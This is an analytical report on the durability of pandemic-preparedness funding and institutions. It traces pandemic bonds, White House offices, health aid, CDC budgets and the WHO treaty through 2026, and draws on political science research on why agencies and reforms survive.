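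The same weakness appeared during COVID-19. The World Health Organization declared an emergency on January 30, 2020, and by the end of February enough people had died in China and Iran to meet the death requirements. But the 12-week rule prevented any payment before late March, and the firm that checked the conditions didn't confirm a payout until mid-April. The Bank then divided $196 million, the most the scheme allowed for a coronavirus, among 64 poor countries, an average of about $3 million each.

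Investors lost $132.5 million on the bonds, while the premium came to about $25 million a year, or $75 million over three years. Critics had also called the bonds a gift to investors, and these figures show they were wrong. The donors were lucky in the timing, since a pandemic came in the last few months of cover.

The scheme kept its money through three quiet years because investors had signed a contract and couldn't withdraw their money if they lost interest, as a legislature can. But the contract ended in July 2020, in the middle of the pandemic, and the Bank dropped its plans for a second issue.

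### The White House office

The White House office was small and cheap, but it was less durable than anything else described here. The Obama administration had closed an earlier health security office in 2009, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Daily Signal's *The Truth About the Charge That Trump ‘Eliminated’ White House Pandemic Office*. After Ebola, it created the Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense within the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president.

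In May 2018 Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer left as head of the directorate, and national security adviser John Bolton broke up the team. This left no senior official working only on global health security, according to the Washington Post report quoted in KFF's *Elimination Of NSC Global Health Security Office*.

Tim Morrison, who ran the directorate that replaced the office, gives a different account in *No, the White House didn’t ‘dissolve’ its pandemic response office*. He points out that Bolton merged three overlapping teams into one, and says the biodefence experts stayed and went on to write a national biodefence strategy. Both accounts can be true, since the expertise largely survived but the senior director responsible for pandemics now also covered nuclear proliferation and terrorism. It's hard to know whether a separate office would have changed much in early 2020, since the president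 could have ignored its advice too.

President Biden restored the directorate on his first day in office (Jacobson, 2021, *Biden restores White House office for global health security*). In 2022 Congress tried to make the arrangement more durable by requiring a second White House body, the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. But KVIA reports that Congress never appropriated money for the office, so other agencies lent it staff and kept paying their salaries.

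The legal requirement gave the office little protection. Six of its staff remained when President Trump returned in January 2025, and all had left by the end of June. The head of the National Security Council's biosecurity team resigned in July. That left both bodies empty, according to an article in Think Global Health by one of the office's former leaders. There was no budget to cut, so Congress did not have to vote.

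The White House appointed Sara Brenner to head its pandemic preparedness office in July 2026, when an Ebola outbreak in Congo was on its way to becoming the largest ever recorded. Brenner was the office's only employee, compared with 15 employees in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. On November 30 the health secretary announced that Brenner would become acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, either in addition to her White House post or in place of it (see ABC News, *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner*, 2026).

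### A board to keep people worried

The World Health Organization and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018 to keep attention on epidemic preparedness from fading when no outbreak was in the news. Its members, who include politicians and health experts, publish assessments of how ready the world is for an epidemic.

The board's first report, published in September 2019, warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill tens of millions of people and called for an end to the "cycle of panic and neglect". A Project Syndicate commentary on the report cited World Bank estimates that most countries could reach an acceptable level of preparedness for $1 to $2 per person per year. Doctors in Wuhan began seeing the first COVID-19 patients about three months after the report came out.

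COVID-19 wasn't a fair test of the monitoring board, because no report could have fixed much in three months. Even with more time, though, the board would have had little power to make governments act. The NTSB can't enforce its recommendations either, but it investigates specific crashes and addresses its findings to named agencies and companies. The monitoring board mostly addresses world leaders in general, and any one of them can easily ignore a warning meant for everybody.

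The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's mandate ends in 2026. In May the board reported in *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) that the world was no safer from pandemics, and it asked governments to create a permanent, independent body to continue the monitoring.

### Did the Ebola investments help in 2020?

The White House's *Global Health Security Agenda Annual Report* (2021) describes partner countries using capacities that the United States had helped them build, such as telephone hotlines. In Uganda, trainees from an epidemiology programme tested truck drivers for COVID-19. These examples are believable, but they are weak evidence of overall success because the American government selected them to show what its own work had achieved.

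GAO's *Global Health Security* (2021) has better evidence. By March 2020 USAID and the CDC had committed more than $1.2 billion for work in at least 34 countries and paid out about $1 billion of it. GAO looked at assessments of 17 partner countries from just before the pandemic. Fourteen had developed or demonstrated capacity in most of the programme's 11 areas, which included laboratories, surveillance and emergency operations. In every country, most capacities had stayed the same or improved since 2016 or 2017.

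"Stayed the same or improved" is a weak standard because it includes no change, and American officials made the assessments in countries where their own agencies were spending the money. The assessments also lacked a comparison with similar countries that got no help. GAO's auditors found that work on animal health lagged behind work on human health, although most new infectious diseases come from animals, and that a veterinary laboratory in Ethiopia had a damaged outer door and exposed wiring.

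The opposite claim, that the investments had already lapsed, relies heavily on the CDC withdrawal that never happened, but some of the other evidence for it is more accurate. The White House directorate was no longer a separate unit, and Reuters reported in March 2020 that the CDC had cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14 since the start of 2017.

The Ebola investments abroad had therefore mostly survived, and they probably helped some countries respond to COVID-19. They could do little about the start of the pandemic, because China wasn't one of the programme's priority countries. Laboratories in Uganda and Senegal also didn't help the United States, where the CDC's first test kits were faulty.

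## COVID-19 and the decline that followed, 2020 to 2026

COVID-19 set off a far bigger funding surge than Ebola had. Health aid to poorer countries had barely grown for ten years, but donors raised it by 44% in 2020, according to *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Micah, Bhangdia and colleagues, 2023). In the United States, Congress gave the CDC emergency money worth several years of its normal budget. Most of the emergency money has since run out, and the American government has taken some of it back. By 2025 health aid was lower than before the pandemic, but the CDC's regular budget has kept nearly all of its increase, before adjusting for inflation.

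### Aid for pandemic preparedness since 1990

The longest record of aid for preparedness comes from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington. Its researchers search descriptions of aid projects for phrases such as "pandemic planning" and "outbreak response", then remove transfers between agencies to avoid double counting. According to Think Global Health, donors gave about $6.5 billion on this measure between 1990 and 2021, less than 1% of all health aid. More than a quarter of that $6.5 billion came in 2020 and 2021.

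The table shows amounts in 2021 prices from Micah and colleagues. The average for the 2000s is from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's *Financing Global Health 2021* (2023).

| Year | Aid for pandemic preparedness ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 53 |
| 2000s, yearly average | 98 |
| 2019 | 477 |
| 2020 | 1,050 |
| 2021 (preliminary) | 787 |

Spending tended to rise after big outbreaks. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's *Investing in Pandemic Preparedness* (2020) reports increases in 2010, after swine flu, and in 2014 and 2015, after Ebola reached West Africa. American support jumped in 2010 and again in 2016, then dropped and stayed lower.

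It's hard to say how large the Ebola surge was. Micah and colleagues cite a separate analysis from 2019, which put preparedness aid at $180 million in 2013, $1.01 billion in 2015 and $478 million in 2017. That gives a retention ratio of 0.36 after two years. But the scale on the institute's 2020 chart stops at $400 million, so the separate analysis must have included a lot of spending that the institute left out. The institute also raised its estimate of aid in 2019 from $374 million in one edition to $477 million in a later one. Inflation explains only about a fifth of that increase, and changes to the search terms probably explain some of the rest.

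Over the longer term, preparedness funding seems to rise after a shock without falling all the way back. In 2019, several years after interest in Ebola had faded, donors gave almost five times as much for preparedness as in an average year of the 2000s.

Preparedness aid doubled in 2020, then fell by a quarter in 2021, although more people died of COVID-19 in the second year. (Micah and colleagues' paper gives the fall as 33.4%, but its figures work out to 25.1%.) That left 54% of the surge in place. Over the same two years, donors spent $37.8 billion on the response to COVID-19, about $20 for every dollar they spent on preparedness. Much of that spending was unavoidable in a pandemic, but it resembles the American pattern of spending far more on disaster relief than on prevention.

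A panel set up by the G20, the group of large economies, wanted donors to give an extra $15 billion a year for preparedness. Micah and colleagues write that preparedness aid in 2020 and 2021 came to 12.2% of this target, but they compare two years of spending with a one-year target. The average per year was about 6%.

### Health aid falls below its old level

Total health aid is only a rough guide to what happened next, because preparedness is a small part of it. *Tracking development assistance for health, 1990–2030* (Apeagyei, Bisignano and colleagues, 2025) estimates that health aid peaked at $80.3 billion in 2021 and fell to $49.6 billion in 2024 and $38.4 billion in 2025, all in 2023 prices. The 2025 figure is preliminary because it relies on budgets that donors had announced by mid-2025. It would be $44 billion in the paper's most optimistic scenario for American spending.

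Micah and colleagues put health aid in 2019 at about $48 billion in the same prices. The retention ratio was therefore about 0.05 in 2024 and −0.3 in 2025. The researchers have revised their estimates between editions, so the 2024 ratio could easily be zero. Either way, nearly the whole surge had gone before the large American aid cuts of 2025.

More recent projections are worse. OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) covers only the health aid that wealthy governments give directly to other countries, which was $17.6 billion in 2024. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects this aid to fall by 29% to 46% between 2024 and 2026. That would leave it 63% below its 2022 peak and at its lowest level since 2008. Several large donors plan further cuts until at least 2028.

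These cuts are small, but they matter for preparedness in the poorest countries. Low-income countries spend less than a thirtieth as much per person on preparedness as advanced economies do, and almost 80% of that money comes from abroad. Their governments therefore can't easily keep a laboratory open when a donor leaves.

### The CDC's regular budget

The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) separates the CDC's core budget from services whose cost depends on demand, such as free vaccines for children. The core budget pays for most of the agency's public health programmes. From 2011 to 2021 it was mostly between $6.5 billion and $8 billion a year. Congress raised it by 9.0% in 2022 and 11.2% in 2023, and has held it roughly flat since, at $9.227 billion in 2026.

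These percentages imply a core budget of about $7.65 billion in 2021 and $9.27 billion in 2023. By 2026 the CDC had therefore kept 97% of the increase, a larger share than was kept after almost any other surge in this history.

But those figures are not adjusted for inflation. The core budget grew by 21% between 2021 and 2026, while consumer prices rose by about 23%, assuming 3% inflation since 2024. The CDC can therefore buy slightly less with its core budget than it could in 2021, and its retention ratio after inflation is below zero.

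| Budget | Before | Peak | Latest | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All health aid, 2023 prices | about $48 billion (2019) | $80.3 billion (2021) | $38.4 billion (2025) | −0.3 |
| CDC core budget, cash | $7.65 billion (2021) | $9.27 billion (2023) | $9.23 billion (2026) | 0.97 |
| CDC core budget, after inflation | | | | slightly below 0 |

The core budget also covers much more than epidemics. Its largest part, $1.43 billion, goes to preventing chronic diseases such as cancer. The part for preparedness and response, which includes the grants that health departments began receiving after the anthrax attacks, fell from $938 million in 2025 to $913 million in 2026.

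For 2026 the White House proposed cutting the CDC's budget by about half. Congress refused and tried to make its decision harder to evade. For years it had listed amounts for individual CDC programmes, now more than 160, in a document that accompanied the budget but had no legal force. The 2026 law made those amounts binding. It also requires the health department to keep enough staff to carry out its duties under the law, and to give Congress 60 days' notice before moving CDC programmes elsewhere in the department.

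The White House has asked for $5.485 billion for the CDC in 2027, 40.6% less than in 2026. Part of that drop comes from a plan to move several programmes to other parts of the health department. Allowing for the moves, the cut is 18.3%, but that is probably too low because it doesn't fully count programmes that the White House wants to shrink or end as well as move. The plan would also abolish a permanent prevention fund that Congress created in 2010. The fund gave the CDC $1.4 billion in 2026, and an increase in that money offset most of a cut in the agency's yearly appropriation.

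### Emergency money and the people it paid

By April 2024 the CDC had received $25.2 billion directly from the COVID-19 relief laws. It also managed more than $40 billion that Congress had given to the wider health department. Together, these sums were more than eight times the agency's core budget in 2021. By comparison, the CDC had received $1.8 billion for Ebola.

Most of this money paid for testing, vaccination and other urgent work. Nobody expected it to be permanent, so ending it with the emergency isn't a sign of neglect. But state and local health departments also used the money for general work they still need to do, such as running laboratories and tracking other diseases.

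Congress cancelled some of the unspent money in 2023, including an estimated $1.5 billion for the CDC, in the law that suspended the federal debt limit. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would take back another $11.4 billion, arguing that the pandemic was over. About $8.9 billion of that came from a programme for disease surveillance and laboratories, according to *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026). Courts blocked the terminations for the states that sued and for Washington, D.C., but the cases were still unresolved at the end of 2025. The Congressional Research Service reports that by May 2026 the department had ended 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion unspent. Some of these grants are probably part of the $11.4 billion, so the two figures can't be added together.

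The department also eliminated thousands of jobs in 2025, including at the CDC, and then reinstated some of the people it had laid off. Congress can restore a budget within a year, but people who have left for other jobs may not come back. Puthiery Va, who runs Maine's health agency, told McKillop and colleagues that uncertainty about funding was her biggest concern because it made planning difficult.

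Funding is due to drop again in 2027. The CDC is giving about $5 billion over five years to 107 health departments and a few national partners, mostly to hire staff and modernise data systems. Much of the money came from a relief law passed in 2021, and the grants end on November 30, 2027. They provide about $1 billion a year, while the regular budget for public health infrastructure is $360 million a year. Maintaining this support could therefore cost Congress another $600 million or more each year.

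The CDC faced a similar deadline when its Ebola money ran out in 2019, and Congress responded by adding about $125 million a year to the agency's regular budget. The coming gap is around five times as large, and the White House is asking for cuts.

One emergency account has lasted much better. In 2018 Congress created a reserve fund that the CDC can use for infectious diseases without waiting for a new law, if the health secretary declares an emergency or decides one is likely. The fund received $600 million in emergency money in 2020 and has received between $10 million and $85 million a year from the regular budget. In March 2026 it still had $541 million available, while an older reserve, the Public Health Emergency Fund, had $56,508.

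### Fewer contracts for vaccines and drugs

The United States also began to withdraw from research it had started during the pandemic. In 2021 it announced a $3.2 billion programme to develop antiviral pills for COVID-19 and other viruses that might cause a pandemic. The next year the National Institutes of Health awarded about $577 million to nine research centres to look for such drugs. It ended their funding in March 2025, saying the money had been for a pandemic that was over. The centres were also working on other families of viruses, so much of their research was preparation for the next pandemic.

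In May 2025 the health department turned to vaccine contracts and cancelled a $590 million award to Moderna for vaccines against pandemic influenza, including bird flu. In August it began winding down 22 projects worth nearly $500 million that used mRNA, the technology behind Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that mRNA vaccines don't protect well against infections of the upper airways. The department has put about $500 million into vaccines made from whole, inactivated viruses instead.

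Kennedy had a point about the limits of COVID-19 vaccines, which protected much better against severe illness than against infection. But mRNA is especially useful at the start of a pandemic, because manufacturers can adapt it quickly. Moderna delivered its first doses for testing about six weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Whole-virus vaccines usually take longer to make, because the manufacturer has to grow the virus. CEPI, the vaccine fund created after Ebola, later offered Moderna up to $54 million, less than a tenth of the cancelled award, to continue with its bird flu vaccine.

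The budget figures don't show this decline, because an agency can keep its money and still abandon the work it was funding. BARDA, the agency that held the mRNA contracts, has more than twice its 2014 budget, before adjusting for inflation.

IPPS's *Implementation Report 2026* (2026) found a similar mismatch internationally, with the science still advancing while political and economic support for preparedness had weakened. IPPS is the secretariat for the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of the discovery of a new pandemic threat.

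### The Pandemic Fund

In 2022 the World Bank launched the Pandemic Fund, which gives poorer countries grants for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers. Unlike the Bank's pandemic bonds, it pays for preparation before an outbreak starts.

The World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) put the total cost of pandemic preparedness at about $31 billion a year, with $26.4 billion for work within countries and $4.7 billion for international work. They estimated that at least $10.5 billion a year would have to come from new foreign aid. Donors first pledged about $2 billion to the Pandemic Fund. Spread over three years, that is around 6% of the new aid needed each year.

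In 2024 the fund asked for another $2 billion, and by the end of October donors had pledged about half of that. The largest pledge was from the United States, for up to $667 million depending on how much other donors gave. The Biden administration made it a few months before leaving office.

By early 2025 the fund had awarded $885 million to projects in 75 countries. It reports that these grants attracted about $6 billion more from governments and development banks. Some of that money would probably have gone to the same laboratories anyway, so crediting it all to the fund is risky. Still, the fund didn't exist before COVID-19, and its grants average several hundred million dollars a year, which is a lot compared with the $477 million donors gave for preparedness in 2019.

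### A treaty without its main bargain

Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They missed their first deadline in May 2024 and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement a year later, more than five years after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency. In the committee vote, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained.

They left the hardest part for an annex. Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous virus would share samples and genetic data, which companies elsewhere need to develop vaccines. In return, participating manufacturers would reserve about 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic for WHO to distribute. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices.

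The bargain is meant to prevent a repeat of 2021, when rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. It is hard to agree on because poorer countries don't want to give away samples without a firm promise of vaccines, while manufacturers want quick access to samples without expensive obligations. Governments were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026 but were still working on it that month. Countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is ready, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to come into force.

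Governments agreed on their first treaties after Chernobyl much faster than on the pandemic agreement. But the pandemic agreement is more demanding than any of the nuclear treaties, since it would commit companies to give up valuable products during a crisis.

In 2024 governments agreed on a more modest reform, amending the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks. The amendments created a new level of alert called a "pandemic emergency" and strengthened cooperation. They came into force for most countries in September 2025. The United States rejected them and left WHO in January 2026.

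### Mpox and Ebola

In May 2026 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank set up after Ebola, reported that access to vaccines, tests and treatments was getting worse. Its report, *A World on the Edge*, draws on a review of six international health emergencies over ten years. Vaccines reached affected low-income countries almost two years after the recent mpox outbreak began, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines.

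The comparison understates the mpox delay, because scientists had to invent the COVID-19 vaccines first, while a vaccine that worked against mpox was already on the market in 2022 and rich countries were using it within months. But mpox was a much smaller threat, which probably explains some of the delay. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, counts 188,847 confirmed cases and 521 deaths worldwide between January 2022 and July 2026, though many cases in Africa are never tested.

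Mpox also led to a useful reform. Four years after the epidemic began, Gavi and its partners launched a global stockpile of mpox vaccine. They aim to decide on each country's request within 48 hours. The poorest countries get the doses free, and others can get them just as quickly and pay Gavi back later. Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, said the 2022 outbreak had made the need for such a system clear.

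Also in May 2026, WHO declared an international emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. By July the outbreak was on course to become the largest ever recorded. Both countries were losing foreign health aid as it spread, with the OECD projecting a fall of 46.6% for Congo and 53.5% for Uganda.

These cuts must have made the response harder, but the outbreak might have grown large without them. Eastern Congo's 2018 outbreak also became very large, even though health aid was much higher then and an effective vaccine was available. Conflict and distrust of health workers made that outbreak hard to stop. Estimating how much the recent cuts added will require a careful study of what closed and when.

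### Why the money fell

Health aid fell by $41.9 billion between 2021 and 2025, and 73% of that fall had happened by 2024. Fading attention is only one reason for the decline. Donors had been buying vaccines, tests and emergency care for COVID-19, and they stopped when the need passed. *Financing fragility and pandemic preparedness in Central Asia* calls the pandemic money "exceptional, not structural". Donors neglected preparedness by turning so little of that money into permanent support for it while they were still paying attention.

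The 2025 cuts had other causes. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, and cancelled about four in five of its roughly 770 global health awards, according to *Financing the transition*. Britain, France and Germany also cut their aid. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's *Financing Global Health 2025* (2025) reports that donors justified their cuts by citing the war in Ukraine, the need to spend more on defence, and the cost of resettling migrants at home. France also doubted whether its health aid worked.

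The changes in health aid fit an explanation based on national politics and budgets better than one based on fading interest in pandemics. Fading interest should have reduced aid for preparedness much more than other health aid, but OECD figures show aid for malaria falling by 60% and aid for tuberculosis by 57%, and neither disease had a comparable funding surge during COVID-19. Japan and Australia, which also went through the pandemic, slightly increased their health aid in 2025.

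Debt also contributed. Britain lowered its aid target from 0.7% to 0.5% of national income in 2021, citing the pandemic's damage to its public finances. Its health aid fell between 2019 and 2021 while most other donors' rose. Many low-income countries are still repaying loans they took out during the pandemic, and higher interest rates have made that more expensive, so they will struggle to replace the aid they are losing.

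In the United States, the decline came partly from anger over school closures, mask rules and vaccine mandates, which many people still remembered well. By early 2023 at least 30 states had passed laws limiting the powers of public health officials, according to a count by The Washington Post, and Republicans controlled nearly all of those states' legislatures. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board found that both Ebola and COVID-19 had damaged trust in government, and that the political divisions outlasted the emergencies. Downs's theory is that interest in a problem fades into boredom, and Higgs's is that the public gets used to emergency powers. Neither predicts a movement against the agencies that handled the crisis.

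This backlash could do more harm by reducing public trust than by cutting budgets. Think Global Health describes research comparing countries during COVID-19, which found that the usual measures of preparedness, such as health-care capacity, did little to predict how well they fared. Infections and vaccine uptake were more closely related to trust in government. Such a comparison can't prove that trust caused the better results, and laboratories and vaccines are still necessary. But even if health departments regain their funding, fewer people may follow their advice.

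## Which institutional features made gains last

Most of the COVID-19 money was gone within five years, whereas the FAA has lasted for nearly seven decades. Political science research on how long agencies, programmes and reforms survive helps explain such differences, but much of it measures only whether an organisation still exists. NASA survived but lost about two-thirds of its funding surge, and Canada's public health agency survived but let its outbreak warnings lapse.

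### How long American agencies last

American government agencies may close more often than a 1976 study by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman suggested. Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended, which seemed to confirm the common belief that agencies are immortal. But he looked only at agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that the government created after 1923 and closed before 1973.

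Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by listing agencies created between 1946 and 1997, whether or not they still existed. Of the 426 agencies, 251 (59%) had ended by the close of 1997, although the paper gives the share as 62%.

The figure exaggerates how much work the government gave up. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it lost its name and changed its functions, but another agency usually took over the work. Programmes seem to last longer. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* describes research on all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. About 15% of programmes end within 20 years, according to a summary the political scientist Eric Patashnik gave on Grossmann's podcast for the Niskanen Center, a think tank. The risk is highest in the first ten years.

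Agencies are especially vulnerable to changes of government. In Lewis's data, an agency's risk of ending in a given year was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk roughly doubled when one party controlled both the White House and Congress. Agencies that Congress created by statute had about half the risk of those created by executive action.

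Two years later, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) used almost the same list to test features that limit a president's control. The table shows the model's estimates, along with one for regulatory agencies.

| Feature | Estimated chance of surviving 50 years |
|---|---|
| Created by statute, not by the executive | 20 to 30 percentage points higher |
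| Budget requests escape the usual White House review | about 60%, against 20% for other agencies |
| Limits on how many leaders may come from one party | more than twice as high |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | about 35%, against 25% |
| Regulates an industry or activity | about 48%, against 25% |

The long-range estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions, because only agencies created in 1946 and 1947 could have reached 50 years by the end of the data. The 15-year estimate is more reliable, and it shows an advantage of 10 to 15 percentage points for agencies created by statute. The estimate for agencies exempt from White House budget review is also less certain, because that group includes government corporations such as Amtrak, which differ from ordinary agencies in other ways.

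Lewis thinks protected agencies last because presidents can't pull them far from what Congress wants, so Congress seldom wants to close them. The data don't test this directly because nobody has a measure of how closely each agency's policies match the views of Congress.

The protections may also be weaker now than in 1997. The NTSB has a limit on how many members can belong to one party, and it sends its budget requests to Congress without the usual White House control. President Trump still removed two of its members, and the Supreme Court has since made such removals easier.

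Outside the United States, a statute may protect an agency less, because a parliamentary majority can change the law more easily. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which traces every agency in the Swedish executive from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments often reorganise agencies to undo constraints their predecessors left.

### Reforms that create their own defenders

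In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik asks why some reforms last after Congress passes them while others erode. The book covers taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation, emissions trading, welfare and government purchasing. *How to sustain reforms*, Kelman's 2008 review, describes these as reforms that served the general public but lacked powerful interest groups behind them. Preparedness has the same political problem, since everyone benefits a little and few people organise to defend it.

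Patashnik argues that reforms last when they break up the old arrangement of interests and create a new one. People who benefit may organise to protect the policy, and businesses may make investments that are profitable only if it continues. A reform can also divide its opponents or remove the institutions that gave them influence. Later politicians then find the policy hard to reverse, even if they would never have voted for it.

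The Affordable Care Act of 2010 shows that passing a law isn't enough to make its gains last. Congress later repealed the law's tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to control Medicare costs. Scheffler (2024) notes that some of the lost provisions never took effect and attributes the losses partly to a trade-off between getting a law passed and making it hard to undo. Patashnik adds that people saw some of the law's costs immediately but had to wait three or four years for its main benefits.

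This disadvantages prevention, whose main benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen. Patashnik told Grossmann that it is much harder to build a broad coalition around rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease, even if they do a great deal of good. When legislators can't fund everything permanently, Patashnik would give short terms to the programmes with the strongest constituencies, since their supporters will fight for renewal. Programmes with scattered beneficiaries need at least ten years to become established. Congress often does the opposite by funding preparedness with emergency money.

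The theory's main weakness is that it's easier to identify the important interests after a reform has survived than to predict them beforehand. Six policy areas are also a small sample. But the theory explains why BARDA, whose suppliers depend on it, has done better than grants for hospital planning.

### When disasters lead to learning

A disaster can produce a new law or agency without anyone having worked out what went wrong. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, describes five common responses:

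1. Governments change policy at once, with little or no investigation.
2. An incomplete investigation states the obvious or protects officials.
3. Policy changes, but not in ways that match what the investigators recommended.
4. A careful investigation leads to no change.
5. A careful investigation leads to changes that address what it found.

Birkland counts only the last as real learning, and his example is the changes NASA made after losing the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The Department of Homeland Security is an example of the third, because the government decided to create it without waiting for the commission on the September 11 attacks.

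Birkland's work on earthquakes and hurricanes is more useful for explaining what happens years later. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland counted New York Times stories about both from January 1990 to October 2002. Only 13 of the 376 hurricane stories (3%) weren't about a particular event, compared with 210 of the 345 earthquake stories (61%). Many of those 210 were about science or the threat of future earthquakes.

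The laws followed a similar pattern. Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977 but did not create one for wind until 2004. Birkland's *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005) credits the earlier earthquake programme to a large community of seismologists and engineers that had been growing since the San Francisco earthquake of 1906. At earthquake hearings held when there had been no recent earthquake, witnesses talked about the national programme, while at hurricane hearings they talked about disaster relief, whether or not there had just been a hurricane.

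There are other possible explanations besides the professional community. Forecasters can warn people about a hurricane but not an earthquake, so earthquakes may cause more dread. Many of the big American earthquakes also struck one state, California, which had the expertise to act on what it learned. And engineers can make buildings safer in an earthquake, while protection from hurricanes often means telling people not to build near the coast.

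Still, expertise that exists before a disaster seems to help. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) draws on the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19 to conclude that governance after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring.

Expertise wasn't enough to save Project Impact, a program the Federal Emergency Management Agency started in 1997 to help communities prepare for natural disasters. Its supporters credited it with limiting the damage from a 2001 earthquake in Seattle. The Bush administration ended it that year, and an attempt in Congress to restore $25 million for it failed. Birkland thinks it was easy to end because it was the agency director's initiative, Congress hadn't required it, and few local supporters spoke up for it.

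### The cases side by side

The table compares the main bodies and programmes from the earlier history. Retention ratios are adjusted for inflation. Where there was no clear surge to measure, the last column describes what happened instead.

| Body | Source of money | Legal mandate | Constituency | Routine use between crises | Who can abolish it | Share of the gain that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
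| FAA | Aviation taxes and appropriations | Statute | Airlines and passengers | Daily air traffic control | Congress | No fall like NASA's |
| NTSB | Yearly appropriations | Statute | Weak | Accident investigations | Congress | Spending more than tripled, 1968–2023 |
| INPO | Nuclear utilities | None, but the insurer requires membership | Reactor owners | Regular plant inspections | Its members | Still active after 47 years |
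| NASA | Yearly appropriations | Statute | Contractors and research centres | Space missions | Congress | 0.39 by 1975 |
| Health department grants (PHEP) | Emergency money, then yearly appropriations | Statute | State and local officials | Planning and salaries | Congress | 0.36 by 2024 |
| Hospital grants (HPP) | Emergency money, then yearly appropriations | Statute | Hospitals and state officials | Local disasters | Congress | 0.28 by 2024 |
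| BioShield and BARDA | Ten-year advance, then yearly appropriations | Statute | Drug and vaccine makers | Development and purchases | Congress | About twice BioShield's original yearly average |
| CDC preparedness work abroad | Emergency money, then yearly appropriations | Budget laws | Weak in Washington | Training and laboratories | Congress | 0.7 to 0.9 by 2020, if spending is spread over five years |
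| CEPI | Pledges lasting several years | None | Vaccine researchers and makers | Vaccine trials | Its donors | Pledges grew |
| Pandemic bonds | Investors and donors | Three-year contract | Weak | None | Nobody before the contract ended | 0 |
| White House health security directorate | White House budget | None | Weak | Coordination | The president | Empty by mid-2025 |
| Public Health Agency of Canada | Federal budget | Statute | Unclear | Yes, but its alerts lapsed | Parliament | Agency survived, warnings weakened |
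| Taiwan's epidemic command centre | Government budget | Statute | Unclear | Influenza in 2009 and 2013 | Legislature | Still worked in 2020 |

Gains seem to last longer when their funding doesn't depend on public alarm. Aviation taxes tend to rise with traffic, and reactor owners need to belong to INPO to keep their usual insurance. The grants for health departments and hospitals need a new appropriation every year, and they have lost about two-thirds of their gains. Kasdin, who studied the durability of federal programmes in *Budgeting Rules and Program Outcomes* (2018), told Grossmann that programmes funded by yearly appropriations were the most likely to end, while those with a dedicated source of income tended to last longer. Grants, health programmes and science programmes also had shorter lives, so preparedness grants fall into several of the short-lived groups.

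But an agency can last on yearly appropriations. The NTSB has grown for decades on them, probably because it costs little to run and there are always accidents to investigate.

The effects of advance funding and emergency funding are harder to separate. Larger yearly budgets for BioShield and BARDA eventually replaced BioShield's ten-year advance, while nobody restocked the masks bought with the 2006 influenza money. Advance funding doesn't fully explain this difference, because manufacturers also lobbied for BioShield.

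Emergency money can lead to permanent funding if someone argues for it before the money runs out, as the CDC did with its Ebola money. The masks had no similar decision point.

The cases are consistent with Lewis on legal status. The White House could break up its health security directorate without asking Congress, and the FEMA director's successors could drop Project Impact. The hospital grants are authorised by statute, and Congress has kept them despite White House requests to end them. However, *What drives program terminations for the federal government?* (Kasdin and McCann, 2022) found that the president's budget request and changes in party control of Congress both affect whether programmes end.

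A statute without money does much less. Congress required the White House pandemic office by law but never funded it, and its staff left.

Regular use appears to maintain skills, though it may not protect budgets. Pilots routinely send NASA reports of near misses, so the analysts always have work. Taiwan used its command centre in two later outbreaks, while Canada let its outbreak alerts lapse. But American hospitals use their preparedness grants for tornadoes and other local disasters, and those grants have kept a smaller share of their funding increase than grants for health departments have. Regularly collected data can also go unused, as the FAA's records of close calls near Washington did before the 2025 collision.

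### Why survival can mislead

The comparison is biased towards bodies that lasted, because people remember them and can still read their reports. Lewis's examples of forgotten agencies include the Grain Futures Administration and the US Shipping Board. Kaufman's study shows how badly this bias can distort a result.

A better method is to trace what happened to everything one shock produced. Of the four new bodies or schemes in this history that came out of the Ebola epidemic, only CEPI has clearly thrived. This list is short and incomplete, but it is less encouraging than the examples of the FAA and INPO.

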